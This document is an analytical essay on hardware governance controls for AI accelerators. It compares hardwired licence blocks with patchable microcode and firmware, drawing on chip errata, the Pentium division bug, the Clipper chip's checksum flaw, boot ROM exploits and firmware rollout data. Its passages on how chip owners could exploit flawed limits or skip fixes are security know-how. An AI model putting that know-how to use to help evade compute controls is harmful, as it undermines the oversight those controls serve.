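In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, cutting the capacity of a shared on-chip memory to one-eighth slowed prompt processing by up to 80% but hardly affected answer generation. Making the same memory respond eight times more slowly had roughly the reverse effect. A regulator who wanted to slow both kinds of work would therefore need both controls. Ma and Forzani allow for a human attacker with physical access, but they assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits. Their results show that a fixed limit could work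 well, but not whether a determined owner could defeat it.

### Blocks that fail shut

With thousands of security blocks, a chip is also more likely to lock out a legitimate owner. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly refusing a valid licence, and one refusal is enough to spoil the chip's work. With 10,000 blocks, about 1% of chips would fail. A chip that tolerated a few dead blocks would avoid most of these failures, but an attacker would no longer have to defeat every block.

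Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use. He expects designers to control the risk with the methods they use for a chip's other components, and he recommends small designs that engineers can verify mathematically. If a chip uses several designs and a fault in any one of them can stop it, each added design gives an attacker more to defeat but is also another possible cause of failure for the owner.

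NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to off-switches in general and calls a hardwired one "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The company has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, and an owner could simply refuse to use the optional software it recommends instead. Its warning about single points of failure applies only partly to Petrie's design, which has no such point on the chip but still depends on a licence issuer. Petrie would reduce that dependence by keeping backup keys in several places and making each licence last for days, so an interruption would not stop the chips at once. Those measures could not repair a block on the chip that wrongly rejects a valid licence.

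## Design mistakes that cannot be corrected after manufacture

If a security block rejected a valid licence, the fault would be an erratum, a documented departure of a manufactured chip from its specification. Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote that almost every modern processor has tens or even hundreds of design errors that its maker discovers after shipment. Engineers would design a hardwired governance feature with the same tools and under similar deadlines, so the history of errata gives some idea of how such a feature could go wrong and what the consequences would be.

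### How errata arise and why testing misses them

An erratum is a mistake in a chip's design, so every chip made from the same masks has it, whereas a speck of dust in the factory can ruin a single chip. Makers call each revision of the masks a stepping. *Hardware Bugs and Fuzzing* (Yan, 2024) quotes Intel's warning that anyone designing for a stepping must assume that every device has all of that stepping's documented errata.

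A chip's specification may leave out a case, or an engineer may misread it. Design software can also introduce mistakes. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) reports that the tool that converts a written design into a circuit silently produced a faulty circuit from a design that had worked in simulation.

Many of the mistakes that survive until sale appear only when events coincide in an unusual way. *ISAAC* (2025) gives an example from AMD's Zen 3 processors. If a program writes data across the boundary between two blocks of memory under certain internal timing conditions, the processor may fail to raise an alert that programmers use for debugging. Test teams measure their progress by coverage, the share of the design that their tests have exercised, but coverage near 100% doesn't guarantee a correct chip, because tests can exercise two events many times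 without ever making them coincide. A chip with 200 events worth watching has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible triples, and more if their order matters.

The most systematic evidence comes from *RemembERR* (2022), an ETH Zürich database of every public erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. Removing duplicates from the 2,563 entries left 743 distinct errata for Intel and 385 for AMD. Two researchers independently classified each one by what triggers it, where it occurs and what it does, then settled their disagreements over seven rounds.

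*RemembERR* reports that 49% of the Intel and AMD processor errata in its database need at least two different kinds of trigger, so a test that varies one condition at a time would miss almost half. The most frequent triggers were changes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and power throttling. A governance feature that slows or stops a chip might well use the same mechanisms. Some bugs persisted through 11 generations of processors. The database covers only errata that the two companies published and doesn't cover AI accelerators, so its counts don't predict how many bugs a licensing circuit would have.

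Few chip designs achieve first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version is good enough to go into production without new masks. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported it, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey's lead scientist put the historical figure at around 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

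The sample included only 320 participants on custom-chip projects, so 5% represents about 16 people. CPU, GPU and AI accelerator projects were strongly represented, which makes the result more relevant to AI chips. Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the fall since then is better established than the longer decline. The company also warns against blaming any single cause, since respondents reported problems with firmware, power and timing as well as logic. The survey counts mistakes that engineers caught before production, and it provides little evidence about how many reached customers or about the odds of a mistake in one small circuit on a large chip.

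### The choices left after sale

Once customers have the chips, the maker can leave a design mistake alone, work around it, disable the faulty function or replace the chip. Makers of ordinary processors often leave mistakes alone. Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9% of its errata in *RemembERR*, and AMD for 28.1%. Many of these faults are so rare or minor that they need no workaround.

A workaround usually changes the software to avoid triggering the flaw, or changes the processor's behaviour through a microcode patch. The Los Angeles Times article *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997) reported that Intel had acknowledged a flaw in its newest processors but said software upgrades could repair it. Such fixes work because the owner wants correct results. If a governance feature is too lenient, a software workaround would depend on the cooperation of the person the feature is supposed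 to restrict.

Disabling a faulty function deprives the owner of whatever benefit it provided, but an owner might welcome the loss of a governance feature. Designers would also have to build in an off switch, and a determined owner would look for a way to use it. Omitting the switch would make the feature harder to defeat, but then nobody could rescue lawful users from a serious design mistake.

The only remaining remedy is replacement, and the best-known example is Intel's Pentium processor. The Pentium divided numbers in steps, looking up each digit of the answer, from −2 to 2, in a table with 2,048 entries. Later steps could compensate for a slightly wrong digit, but five entries held 0 instead of 2, which was too large an error to correct.

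Intel blamed the Pentium's division bug on a script that had left five entries out of a lookup table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors on a chip, instead finds 16 missing entries, 11 of which happened to cause no division errors. It traces the missing entries to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

Intel's own testing found the Pentium's division flaw in May 1994, about a year after the chip's launch, and the company quietly corrected new chips. Intel considered the flaw trivial because only one in 9 billion random divisions gave a wrong result. At that rate, a billion random tests would have about a 10% chance of finding it. But a million computers each doing 1,000 random divisions per day would together produce a wrong result every nine days on average. That October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers,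 noticed that his Pentium gave the wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441.

At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers in December, Intel offered a replacement to everyone. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off processors. Before the total was known, the Los Angeles Times article *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* reported analysts' estimates of $150 million to $800 million. These valued the chips at their production cost, only about $30 each. The highest estimate assumed that about half of the 8 million buyers would ask for a replacement.

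Engineers easily corrected the error by adding the missing entries and changing one of the masks for the chip's metal wiring. Most of the expense came from the chips that Intel had already made.

NVIDIA found a problem with its Blackwell accelerators when it was cheaper to fix. In August 2024 the company said it had changed a mask to improve the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall* (Oreskovic, 2024) cites a report that a design flaw would delay shipments by three months or more. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said no functional changes were necessary. According to the finance chief's commentary quoted by Fierce Sensors, customers had received only samples, and NVIDIA still expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the fourth quarter. Blackwell is therefore evidence of how long a mask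 change can take at a leading company, but not of a faulty function reaching the market.

### Flaws in read-only start-up code

Mistakes in boot ROM are especially serious because this code performs the first signature check. Three cases became public between 2018 and 2020.

In April 2018, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch console. The ROM failed to check the length of a request. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by the end of the previous month. The ROM accepted patches stored in fuses, but a production fuse blocked further patches before the chips left the factory. NVIDIA could therefore patch new chips during manufacture but could not fix the consoles already sold.

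In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published a flaw in the boot ROM of hundreds of millions of iPhones, from the 4S to the X. It came from a memory-handling mistake in the USB code. Boot ROM can't be changed after manufacture, so the only complete remedy was to buy a phone with one of the newer processors Apple had begun selling in 2018, which didn't have the flaw. An attacker needed physical access to the phone, which limited the danger for most people. The same requirement wouldn't protect an AI chip's governance features from the chip's owner, who always has physical access.

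In March 2020, the security firm Positive Technologies described a flaw in a security controller found in nearly all Intel chipsets from the previous five years. The controller's boot ROM left some memory briefly unprotected during start-up. Intel issued firmware updates that blocked known ways of exploiting the flaw, but it couldn't change the ROM. The controller also protected keys used for attestation, so the flaw threatened the chip's ability to prove what software it was running.

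A governance feature in signed firmware also depends on the boot ROM's first check, so these cases are weaker evidence for firmware over hardwiring than they might seem. They do support keeping permanent code as small as possible, because the mistake in both the Switch and the iPhone was in USB code, which has little to do with checking a signature.

### The Clipper chip

The closest precedent for a hardwired governance feature is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it and release their halves to authorised investigators.

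Before a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt it. The sending chip then transmitted a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's own secret key, along with the chip's identity number and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was valid. Without this check, users could have sent a meaningless field and kept the call private from investigators.

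*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, a 1994 paper by Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, describes a weakness in the standard's 16-bit checksum. The checksum has only 65,536 values, so about one in 65,536 random fields would pass the test. With the equipment Blaze examined, finding one took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for an ordinary telephone call but practical for a stored message. A 32-bit checksum would have multiplied the time by 65,536, to about five years.

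The designers had protected the chip's circuits against tampering, and the circuits worked correctly, but the test they carried out was weak enough to defeat without opening the chip. The checksum's length was fixed in hardware, so the government couldn't lengthen it in chips already installed in telephones.

The flaw probably didn't kill the project alone. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed government access to the keys, the encryption method was secret, and people could get strong encryption software that didn't give the government access. Few customers other than the Department of Justice bought the telephones, and by 1996 the project was effectively over. Clipper shows that a hardwired rule can fail because of a flaw in its protocol, but it doesn't show whether such a rule could work with better engineering and willing buyers.

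### NVIDIA's argument against hard-coded controls

NVIDIA published its objection to kill switches in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, and the company argues that a criminal or a hostile state could also use a remote control that can disable them. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA also argues that good security has several layers, so that one mistake cannot bring down the whole system, whereas a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. It adds that buyers who know about the switch will lose confidence in American technology.

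Much of this wording concerns hidden controls. NVIDIA criticises switches that operate "without user knowledge and consent" and says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. A government could avoid that objection by publishing a feature's design, telling buyers what it does and letting outsiders inspect it. None of the five features common in governance proposals needs to be secret. Petrie's off-switch is public, and each chip would request its licence openly.

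Disclosing a governance feature does not resolve every objection to it. A thief who steals the licence issuer's signing key can misuse it even if everyone knows the key exists. A publicly disclosed off-switch can still contain an unknown mistake, which nobody can correct if the switch is hardwired. Foreign customers may also distrust a control because they know which government holds the keys. Consent is harder to judge, because a buyer who must accept the feature to get any advanced chip has been told about it but has little choice.

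The White House publicly announced the government's access to Clipper, NVIDIA's own example, although the cipher remained classified. This makes Clipper a better argument against disclosed controls than against secret ones. But NVIDIA's summary, which mentions malicious parties tampering with the software, gives a misleading picture of the best-known flaw. The flaw Blaze discovered let users keep their encryption while escaping government access, but did not let criminals listen to other people's calls.

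The essay also cites the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws disclosed in 2018, as a case where industry moved to eliminate a risk. Companies mostly handled these hardware flaws through software and microcode updates, which often slowed the processors. The example supports NVIDIA's preference for updatable controls, but it doesn't support a ban on controls in general, and a control in firmware could still be a kill switch.

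### Blocking lawful use and permitting forbidden use

A mistake in a governance feature can block uses that the rule allows or permit uses that it forbids. NVIDIA worries mainly about wrongful blocking, whereas the Clipper flaw permitted forbidden use. These two kinds of mistake differ in whom they harm, who notices them and what anyone can do about them.

Consider an illustrative fleet of 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total, and rent for $2 an hour. Suppose a flaw makes each chip wrongly halt once every ten years on average. The fleet would then have 10,000 halts a year. If each halt interrupts a training job on 1,000 chips and costs half an hour of work, the annual loss is:

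10,000 × 1,000 × 0.5 hours × $2 = $10 million

Over five years, the loss from these halts comes to $50 million, or 1.7% of the purchase price. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare, and they roughly guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would typically be a significant burden. A flaw that appears only once in ten years on any given chip could therefore matter, because large training jobs tie many chips together. If each halt stopped only one chip for half an hour, the loss would be $10,000 a year instead of $10 million.

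Permanent lockouts cost more per chip than temporary ones. If a flaw permanently disabled 1% of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, replacing those 1,000 chips would cost $30 million, and the owner would lose work while waiting for the new ones.

Operators already allow for some hardware failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analyzes two and a half years of error records from Delta, a large AI system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. Its projections suggest that larger systems would need 5–20% more capacity to handle GPU failures. Delta's most vulnerable GPU hardware component was the GPU System Processor, a controller that runs NVIDIA's firmware. A governance rule placed there could stop working whenever the controller failed, so moving the rule into firmware might not reduce wrongful blocking.

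Now suppose that the same 100,000 chips have a networking limit that owners can exceed because of a design mistake. The owners lose nothing, and any damage falls on whoever the limit was meant to protect. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone uses the flaw to cause $10 billion of damage, and the chips remain important for four years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Counting one event at most, the expected damage is $1.85 billion.

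Replacing every chip would cost $3 billion, more than the expected damage. Inspections might be a better choice. Inspecting 100 data centres at $200,000 each per year would cost $80 million over the four years, which would be worthwhile if it reduced the expected damage by more than about 4.3%. If the damage were $20 billion instead of $10 billion, full replacement would also be worthwhile, provided the factories could supply enough chips in time.

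The prices in these examples are easier to estimate than the 5%. They also don't reflect that wrongful blocking is more likely to be reported than wrongful permission. An owner whose chips stop will complain the same day, as Nicely did once he had ruled out other causes for his wrong answers. An owner who discovers that a limit doesn't work has good reason to keep quiet. A regulator may therefore hear about many cases of wrongful blocking and none of wrongful permission, even if wrongful permission is more common.

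A licence block could let the chip keep working for a day after a failed check. This would protect lawful users from brief faults, but it would also give unlawful users an extra day of use. If the block is hardwired, the designer must choose the length of this grace period before anyone knows how often checks will fail.

### What a mathematical proof can rule out

Supporters of small hardwired features reply that engineers can formally verify them, which gives stronger assurance than testing. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property in every situation the model allows. This is difficult for an entire accelerator but much easier for a licence block with about 40,000 transistors.

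The central property of a licence block is that the chip never does more work than its licences allow. Let L be the number of operations licensed since the power came on, W the number completed, and A the allowance remaining. The design should always satisfy:

W + A = L

Let L be the total number of operations licensed, A the number still available, and W the number performed. All three are 0 at power-on, so L = A + W. A valid licence adds the same amount to L and A, and each operation adds 1 to W and subtracts 1 from A, so the equation continues to hold. An operation can happen only when A is above 0, so A never falls below 0 and W can never exceed L, however long the chip runs.

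A proof can expose errors that occur at the limits of a counter. A 32-bit counter can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. If a new licence pushes the remaining allowance above that, the counter may wrap round to a small number and wrongly block an owner who has just received more allowance. If a faulty circuit subtracts 1 when the allowance is already 0, the counter may jump to its maximum and permit more than 4 billion unlicensed operations. Random tests could easily miss both errors, but a verification tool would report that the proof fails and show the steps that cause the failure.

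Larger proofs can take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. A licence block is far simpler, and a small circuit with a fixed number of states is well suited to the formal tools that chip designers have used for decades.

AI can also speed up the work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) surveys systems that use language models to identify what needs protection, propose attacks and write the properties for a formal tool to check. A proof checker will reject an invalid proof, so a model's mistakes in writing one do little harm, but no similar check guarantees that the model chose the right property to prove.

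*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* describes a project in which the developer, working with a language model, settled on ten wrong diagnoses and later corrected them. In one case, about 84,000 checks without a failure led to a claim that the design was free of faults, but longer runs revealed a bug. In another, the developer spent months attributing a hardware mistake to an unreliable driver. A register had kept an old value after a reset that should have cleared it. The paper reports that simulation, tests with known answers and tests on the physical device each caught problems that the others missed.

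That register is a useful warning for designers of a licence block. The proof that W never exceeds L assumes that the allowance starts at 0. If any kind of reset leaves an old allowance in place, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the chip. Engineers would need to prove that every kind of reset clears the counter, then check that the manufactured circuit does the same. They would also need other defences against an owner who disturbs the voltage, since a proof about logic normally assumes that the transistors work correctly.

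A proof can also confirm that a circuit follows the wrong specification. Engineers could have proved that the Pentium matched its lookup table, because the error was in the table. Trying to prove that the processor always gave the correct quotient would have exposed the error. Similarly, Clipper's engineers could have proved that its receiving chip accepted only fields with valid checksums, but finding the flaw required checking how hard it was to forge a field with a valid checksum.

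Whether a design is secure can also depend on the rest of the system. Hasan and colleagues tested a control module in NVIDIA's open-source Deep Learning Accelerator. In simulation, 30 of 31 requests reached other parts of the accelerator without any check on whether the sender had permission. The remaining request went to an unused address. The missing check might be harmless in a finished product that blocks untrusted senders before they reach the module, so studying the module alone could not show whether the product was secure. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* similarly says that whole products can fail under real conditions even though their formal properties passed.

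The hardest part of a governance feature to specify may be the rule it enforces. Engineers can prove that a meter counts every multiplication in a particular arithmetic unit, but not that this count will still be a good measure of dangerous AI development in five years. Formal verification therefore works well against mistakes in a small, stable mechanism, such as a signature check or a counter, but helps little with uncertainty about what the mechanism should restrict.

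### How long a corrected chip takes to matter

If a proof misses a flaw in a circuit that cannot be patched, the remedy is a new generation of chips. Petrie and Aarne's ranges for redesigning chips and displacing old ones add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins active work. If work began on 1 January 2027, the new chips would replace the old ones in frontier AI development between September 2030 and late November 2034.

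That estimate is for a new feature, and correcting an existing one could be faster. The Pentium fix needed only one new metal mask, and the reported delay for Blackwell was three months or more. Even if a correction took three months and every maker adopted it immediately, displacing the chips already in use would bring the total to about three to four years. Better engineering can shorten the redesign but does little to speed up displacement.

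How soon new chips displace the flawed ones depends on how quickly the world adds computing power. If the total doubled every year and nobody retired old chips, the flawed chips would provide one-eighth of it after three years. If growth slowed to 40% a year, reaching one-eighth would take a little over six years. Petrie and Aarne also expect slower growth to lengthen the wait, and they doubt that the current pace can continue much beyond 2030, because AI chips would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

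Old chips no longer matter much for the largest training runs once newer ones displace them, but their owners can still use them for smaller jobs or sell them. Owners will probably scrap a chip early if it wrongly blocks lawful work, while a chip whose limit doesn't work may fetch a good price second-hand.

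## Microcode and firmware patches as repair after sale

A chipmaker that can patch chips already in use doesn't have to wait years for corrected chips to replace them. Intel has sold processors with patchable microcode since 1995, the year after the Pentium's division bug became public, and AMD has done so since 1999. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the Pentium bug pushed chipmakers to develop microcode updates.

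### How a microcode patch reaches a processor

Microcode is the set of internal instructions a processor uses to carry out its more complex machine instructions. Fixed circuits handle simple, frequent instructions, such as addition. For a complex one, the processor looks up a sequence of smaller steps in a read-only memory on the chip. Koppe and colleagues took apart an AMD processor from 2004 and found three blocks of this memory, a form of mask ROM, each with room for 30 kilobytes.

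A patch leaves the ROM as it is and diverts the processor around the faulty steps:

1. The maker writes replacement steps, signs the patch and sends it to computer makers and operating-system developers.
2. Each time the computer starts, its start-up firmware (the BIOS) or its operating system gives the patch to the processor.
3. The processor checks the patch and copies it into a small working memory beside the microcode ROM.
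4. It puts the ROM addresses of the faulty steps into a few match registers, which act as tripwires.
5. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it runs the replacement steps instead, and can then return to the ROM.

Loading a patch took around 5,000 clock cycles, or a few millionths of a second, on the older AMD processors that Koppe and colleagues studied. Those processors checked patches only for accidental errors. Intel has signed its patches since 1995, and AMD introduced strong cryptographic protection in 2011.

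A patch can change only part of a processor. The AMD chips' ROM could hold thousands of addressable groups of steps, but the chips had only eight match registers, so a patch could divert the processor at no more than eight places. The team found no way to intercept instructions that fixed circuits decode. The extra checks in a patch can also slow the processor. In AMD's first patchable design, the update mechanism was defective. The processors the team studied date from 2003 to 2013, and makers publish little about how much room newer ones have for patches.

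Makers can use patches to add functions as well as fix faults. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) describes both as ways to change a processor without recalling it. But a new function can only use circuits that the chip already has.

The working memory loses its contents when the processor resets, so something must load the patch again at every start. Intel prefers to load it before the BIOS runs its first instruction, because some parts of a patch have no effect if they arrive later. The operating system can then load a newer version if it has one. Each Intel patch generally contains the fixes from earlier ones. Some patches also stop the processor from accepting an older version afterwards.

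A recent AMD fault shows that microcode repair can work well. In October 2025, AMD announced that an instruction for generating random numbers on its Zen 5 processors could return 0 too often while reporting success. It had microcode ready for its main server processors five days later, and gave most desktop makers a fix on 25 November. Until then, programmers could use the 64-bit version of the instruction, which worked correctly. The same fault would be much worse in one of Petrie's hardwired licence blocks, because the block would repeat its nonces and accept old licences, and a microcode update could not fix it.

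### Firmware kept in flash memory

An accelerator's controllers typically run firmware from flash memory, where an update overwrites the old program. The maker can therefore rewrite the whole program instead of diverting it at a few addresses, but the new version must still fit in the memory and work with the existing circuits.

A processor loses a microcode patch at reset and returns to its factory microcode unless the system reloads the patch. A controller keeps updated flash firmware until someone replaces it, and rollback protection can prevent a return to the old version. Flash is therefore the better place for a governance rule that an owner might want to remove.

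In practice, microcode and firmware patches overlap, because the BIOS that loads a microcode patch is itself firmware in flash memory. A processor maker often has to send its patch to motherboard and server makers, which build it into a new BIOS, test it and publish it. Each of these companies can delay the repair, and the owner must then install the new BIOS and restart the machine.

A firmware update can also depend on the function that is broken. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in a network card that Meta designed for its servers. About 3% of the deployed cards failed when a server tried to boot over the network, which Meta's standard upgrade process required. The process also skipped any group of servers with one under repair, so it left out the servers that needed the fix. The repair took six weeks when it should have taken one. A governance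 feature could cause a similar problem if it wrongly halted a chip that could not accept an update while halted. Designers should therefore keep the update path working even when the feature has stopped everything else.

### Spectre: a patch withdrawn and a cost in speed

To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. The Spectre flaws, disclosed in January 2018, let a program extract secrets from the traces that wrong guesses leave behind. Intel's microcode patch added a control that operating systems could use to restrict the guessing, so owners needed both new microcode and new software.

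Within days of the release, Intel was investigating reports that patched computers with two generations of its processors were restarting more often. Lenovo stopped distributing the update for those machines. Security Boulevard's *More OEMs Pull Spectre Patches As Intel Confirms Reboot Issues* (2018) reports that on 22 January Intel said it had found the cause and advised everyone to stop installing the patch, and that HP and Dell withdrew their BIOS updates. An operator that had waited two weeks would have avoided the faulty version, unless a regulator required owners to install every update immediately.

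The repair also made processors slower. Intel tested the microcode and software fixes together on servers that month and measured a performance loss of 0–2% on general computing benchmarks, 4% on a simulated stockbroking system, and 18% on a storage test that kept the processor fully busy. In April Intel dropped its plans to patch several older processor families, listing as one reason that some designs ruled out a practical fix.

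Most owners accepted the slowdown because the flaw threatened their own data. Few would accept an 18% slowdown to repair a use meter, so a governance fix that owners install voluntarily must have very little effect on performance.

### Intel's voltage patches: prevention without repair

In 2024 Intel traced crashes in its 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors to a circuit that distributes the clock signal, which ages too quickly under high voltage and temperature. Some motherboards were supplying more power than Intel recommended, but Intel's own code was also a cause. One microcode routine let the top models run too fast when hot, another requested high voltages too often and for too long, and microcode and BIOS code together raised the voltage while the processor was nearly idle.

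Intel issued patches in June, August and September. The August patch blocked voltage requests above 1.55 volts, and Intel called it a preventative measure for processors that did not yet show symptoms. The patch could not repair circuits that had already aged. Windows Central's *Intel's 13th and 14th Gen CPU instability damage is irreversible* reported that Intel planned no full recall and told affected customers to contact its support team. The September patch caused no measurable slowdown in Intel's tests. Intel later released a fourth patch after a limited number of reports about computers that had run for days under light loads.

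In this case, microcode errors permanently damaged hardware, which weakens the argument that mistakes are safer in updatable code. If a governance feature slowed an accelerator by changing its voltage or clock settings, a faulty release could likewise shorten the life of every chip it was installed on.

Similarly, a late patch to a governance feature cannot undo earlier misuse. Suppose a developer exploits a flaw in a networking limit to train a forbidden model before the maker issues a fix. The patch can prevent the next training run, but the developer still has the model.

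### AMD's signature flaw: a fault in the update mechanism

All of these repairs depend on the processor being able to tell the maker's patch from a forged one. In September 2024, five Google researchers reported to AMD that its processors could not do this reliably. According to the Google advisory quoted in Security Affairs' *AMD fixed a flaw that allowed to load malicious microcode*, the processors used an insecure hash function to validate signatures. With a weak hash, someone can make a different file that passes the same check, so anyone with administrator rights on a computer could load microcode that AMD had never approved.

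AMD disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. The researchers had demonstrated it on Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors, and AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors in April. The affected server processors range from the EPYC 7001 series, launched in 2017, to the EPYC 9005 series.

According to AMD, the faulty check is in the processor's ROM. The repair is a microcode patch, loaded by the BIOS at start-up, that makes the processor check later patches properly. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating-system update alone cannot fully fix the problem, so owners depend on their computer makers for a new BIOS. AMD had sent those makers the repair for four generations of server processors in December 2024, but its target for the newest generation was April 2025, two months after disclosure. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) lists a separate BIOS version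 for each family of server boards. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug* reports that the motherboard maker MSI announced a desktop version on 25 April.

The repair also divided machines by whether their BIOS had been updated. Newer AMD patches have a different signature format, which a processor with an old BIOS can't verify. Updated versions of Linux detect such a machine and load the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. The machine keeps the protection that microcode provides, but it can't get later fixes through the operating system, which is easier than updating the BIOS.

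For most owners the flaw was a limited danger, because an attacker first needed administrator rights. It mattered more to cloud customers who rely on AMD's processors to keep their data private from the company that runs the servers. A similar flaw would also matter more for a governance feature, because the person it guards against has administrator rights from the start. An owner could preserve the flaw by keeping the old BIOS, though AMD's attestation reports let a cloud customer check whether a machine has the repair.

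The flaw partly supports both sides of the choice between silicon and firmware. The mistake was in the fixed part of the update mechanism, and AMD could repair it only because the rest was changeable. But the flaw also put firmware updates themselves at risk. If a governance rule in firmware depends on a fixed signature check, that check needs more careful design than anything else on the chip, including a hash function that will still be secure when the last chip is taken out of service.

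### How quickly data centres install firmware

Other controllers in AI servers receive repairs through the same supply chain. A baseboard management controller is a small computer on a server's main board that lets administrators remotely install an operating system or switch the power on and off. NVIDIA's DGX H100, an AI server, has one. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a firmware package common on these controllers and built working attacks on nine of them to judge the danger.

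In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's widely used firmware for baseboard management controllers. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* explains that it let an attacker bypass the login over a network. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs. AMI wrote a fix, but each server maker then had to release its own version. Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025) reported on 24 April that server makers were still slowly releasing these. SC Media describes a longer delay, in which Eclypsium found a critical controller flaw from 2019 still present on one maker's servers three years later.

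The best measurements of firmware installation come from Meta's network cards. Gupta and colleagues report that Meta's ordinary maintenance system takes servers out of service in batches, updates them and returns them. At best, new firmware reached 90% of the fleet in about 60 days, and the last servers took more than 120 days. Between 5% and 10% of servers were out of reach for long periods because a neighbouring server was under repair. Meta then built a second system that updates individual cards without waiting for the next batch, which cut the time to reach 90% to less than four weeks.

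When Meta's card began silently corrupting data in memory, its engineers spent two weeks reproducing the fault, one week writing a fix and two weeks testing it. The new firmware reached 96% of the fleet within another five weeks. For cards from outside suppliers, whose firmware Meta couldn't change itself, faults typically took around five months to resolve, and one took the supplier 52 weeks to fix.

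These figures come from one company and concern network cards, but they probably show close to the best an owner can do, because Meta wrote the firmware, owned the servers and badly wanted the repairs. Even its slowest servers got new firmware in a little over 120 days. Replacing flawed chips with corrected ones would take three years or more, about nine times as long.

### More flaws to fix in 2026

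Operators now have many more patches to choose among. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities by 13 November 2026. The website CVE.ICU, which keeps its own count, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

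By CVE.ICU's count, about 132 vulnerabilities were recorded per day in 2025 and 308 per day in 2026. At those rates, about 7,900 new ones would have appeared in 2025, and 18,500 in 2026, during the 60 days that Meta's ordinary system needed to reach 90% coverage. Most don't involve chip firmware, but a firmware update usually means taking a server out of service, and operators can't do that for every new vulnerability.

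Attackers use only about 1.4% of the flaws, according to VulnCheck. The Next Web reports that the number known to be exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number published rose by 45%. Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used 14. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that, by Google's figures, exploitation grew by almost 100%.

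Fast patching doesn't help when attackers find a flaw first. Garrity (2026) found that 23.43% of the exploited vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year showed signs of use on or before the day they were published, so even Meta's four weeks would have been too slow for them.

The usual advice is to patch the most dangerous flaws first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends ranking flaws by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the affected machines and the effect on the business. By those standards, a flaw in a governance feature would rank near the bottom. If a use meter counts too few operations, for example, the operator loses no data, money or working time. Even an operator with no wish to evade the rule could therefore put off the fix for months.

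### Owners who would rather keep the flaw

Almost all the evidence on firmware repair comes from owners who wanted the repairs. Meta's figures are therefore a fair guide to how quickly owners would install a fix for chips that wrongly halt, but not to how quickly they would install a fix for a feature that permits forbidden use.

If the Clipper chip's 16-bit checksum had been in firmware, the government could have issued a 32-bit version within months. But two callers who were exploiting the short checksum to keep investigators out would have declined to install it.

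Average installation rates can hide this problem. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 accelerators has a faulty networking limit, and the owners of 10,000 of them want to exploit it. If the other owners update at the pace of Meta's ordinary system, 81,000 chips have the fix after 60 days and nearly 90,000 have it a few months later. A regulator would then see 90% coverage, which is a good result for an ordinary security patch, but the 10,000 chips without the fix would be the ones it was meant for. Petrie considers unauthorised use a serious concern at 10,000 chips.

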